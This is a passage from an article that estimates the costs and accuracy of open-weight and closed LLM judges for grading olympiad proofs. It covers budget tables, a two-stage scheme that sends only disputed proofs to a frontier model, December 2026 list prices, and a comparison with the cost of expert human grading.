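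Users of a closed judge don't have that option. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes past notices that access to Claude Fable 5 was unavailable and that the company later restored it. A group using that model as its judge would have had to wait or switch judges partway through a grading run. Makers also retire old models. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, marks GPT-4.1, one of the judges in the 2025 Open Proof Corpus comparison, as deprecated.

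### A budget for 4,800 gradings

A benchmark that tests 20 models on 60 problems, with four attempts at each, needs 4,800 gradings. That is 24 times Grayzel's sample of 200, so the costs below are 24 times what he paid in May 2026.

| Judge | Calls per proof | Cost of 4,800 gradings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | $8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, three passes required | 3 | $23 |
| GPT-OSS, DeepSeek and Gemma together | 3 | $42 |
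| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default effort | 1 | $170 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 1 | $687 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | $779 |

Twelve calls to GPT-OSS per proof would cost about $92 if each call used as many tokens as in Grayzel's study. That is still less than the cost of one call to Gemini per proof at default effort.

Grading isn't urgent, so a group can often use discounts for slower service. Anthropic charges half price for Opus 4.7 in batches, which would cut the $779 cost to about $390. Reusing stored input saves much less. Gradings of the same problem share instructions and a reference solution, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has already stored. But if each grading uses 3,000 input tokens at $5 per million, input accounts for only 1.5 of the 16 cents, so storing it would save less than a tenth of the bill.

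### Sending only disputed proofs to a frontier judge

A two-stage scheme has the three open-weight judges grade everything and calls Opus only when they disagree. Its cost depends on how often they split, which follows from Grayzel's results on all 1,000 proofs. All three judges passed 310 proofs and at least two passed 418, so exactly two passed 108. Individually, DeepSeek passed 340, GPT-OSS 423 and Gemma 508, for a total of 1,271 passes. If exactly one judge passed $x$ proofs, then

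$$3 \times 310 + 2 \times 108 + x = 1271,$$

so $x$ is 125. The judges therefore split on 108 + 125 = 233 proofs, or about 23%. For 4,800 gradings, the cost in dollars is

$$41.52 + 4800 \times 0.233 \times 0.162 \approx 223.$$

This is less than a third of the cost of sending every proof to Opus. With Gemini at default effort as the second judge, the total would be about $81. The split rate depends on the proofs, though. The same calculation gives 18% for ProofBench, which would lower the cost with Opus to about $181.

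Nobody has measured this scheme's accuracy on Grayzel's benchmark, because Opus graded only the 200 validation proofs. In his results, the three judges agreed on 767 proofs and were wrong on 57 of them, accepting 45 flawed proofs and rejecting 12 correct ones. Opus would not see any of these 767, so even if it graded all the others correctly, the scheme would agree with the human graders only 94.3% of the time.

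Opus also has to do better than the unanimity rule, which fails all 233 disputed proofs at no extra cost. That rule is right on 73% of them, since the human graders failed 169. If Opus were right on 80%, overall agreement would rise from 87.9% to 89.6%, for an extra $181. Its 85.5% agreement on the validation sample may overstate how well it would do on the disputed proofs, which are probably harder to grade than average.

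*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests two-stage schemes outside mathematics and measures how often the second judge repeats the first one's errors. Its subtitle describes the cheaper judges as "wrong in the same places". If that is also true when grading proofs, Opus will correct fewer of the open-weight judges' mistakes than its overall accuracy suggests.

### Prices in December 2026

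The price gap between open-weight and closed judges is less clear than it was in May. The table uses list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI, Google, Google Cloud, OpenRouter and Doubleword, in dollars per million tokens. The last column assumes 3,000 input and 6,000 output tokens per grading, which is roughly consistent with what Grayzel paid for Opus 4.7.

| Model | Weights | Input | Output | Cost of 4,800 gradings |
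|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1,267 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1,267 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | $4.00 | $20.00 | $634 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | closed | $4.00 | $20.00 | $634 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | $317 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | $0.75 | $3.75 | $119 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | $16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, July weights | open | $0.09 | $0.18 | $6 |
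| GPT-OSS-120B | open | $0.03 to $0.35 | $0.15 to $0.95 | $5 to $29 |

The last column compares prices but doesn't predict the cost of a run, because models differ widely in how many tokens they use. Gemini 3.1 Pro at default effort used less than half as many tokens as the table assumes.

Claude Haiku 5.5 is a closed model, but its price falls within the range that hosts charge for GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI has listed its small closed model, GPT-6 Luna, at the same price. Grayzel tested neither as a judge of olympiad proofs, although Haiku came third on SAGE, the benchmark of handwritten undergraduate work. If such models can judge proofs accurately enough, the main advantage of open-weight judges will be that their weights stay fixed.

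Prices can also change during a study. The price of Gemini 4 Argon doubled on December 1, 2026, when a promotion ended, and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on January 1, 2027. But Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than the version before it.

These sums are small next to the cost of expert grading. The QEDBENCH experts spent more than 1,000 hours on five models' proofs for 272 problems, or at least 44 minutes per proof. At that rate, 4,800 proofs would take more than 3,500 hours and, at an assumed wage of $50 an hour, cost about $176,000. Olympiad proofs may be quicker to grade than university mathematics. But at the same rate, even a sample of 100 proofs would cost about $3,700, nearly five times as much as having Opus 4.7 grade all 4,800.
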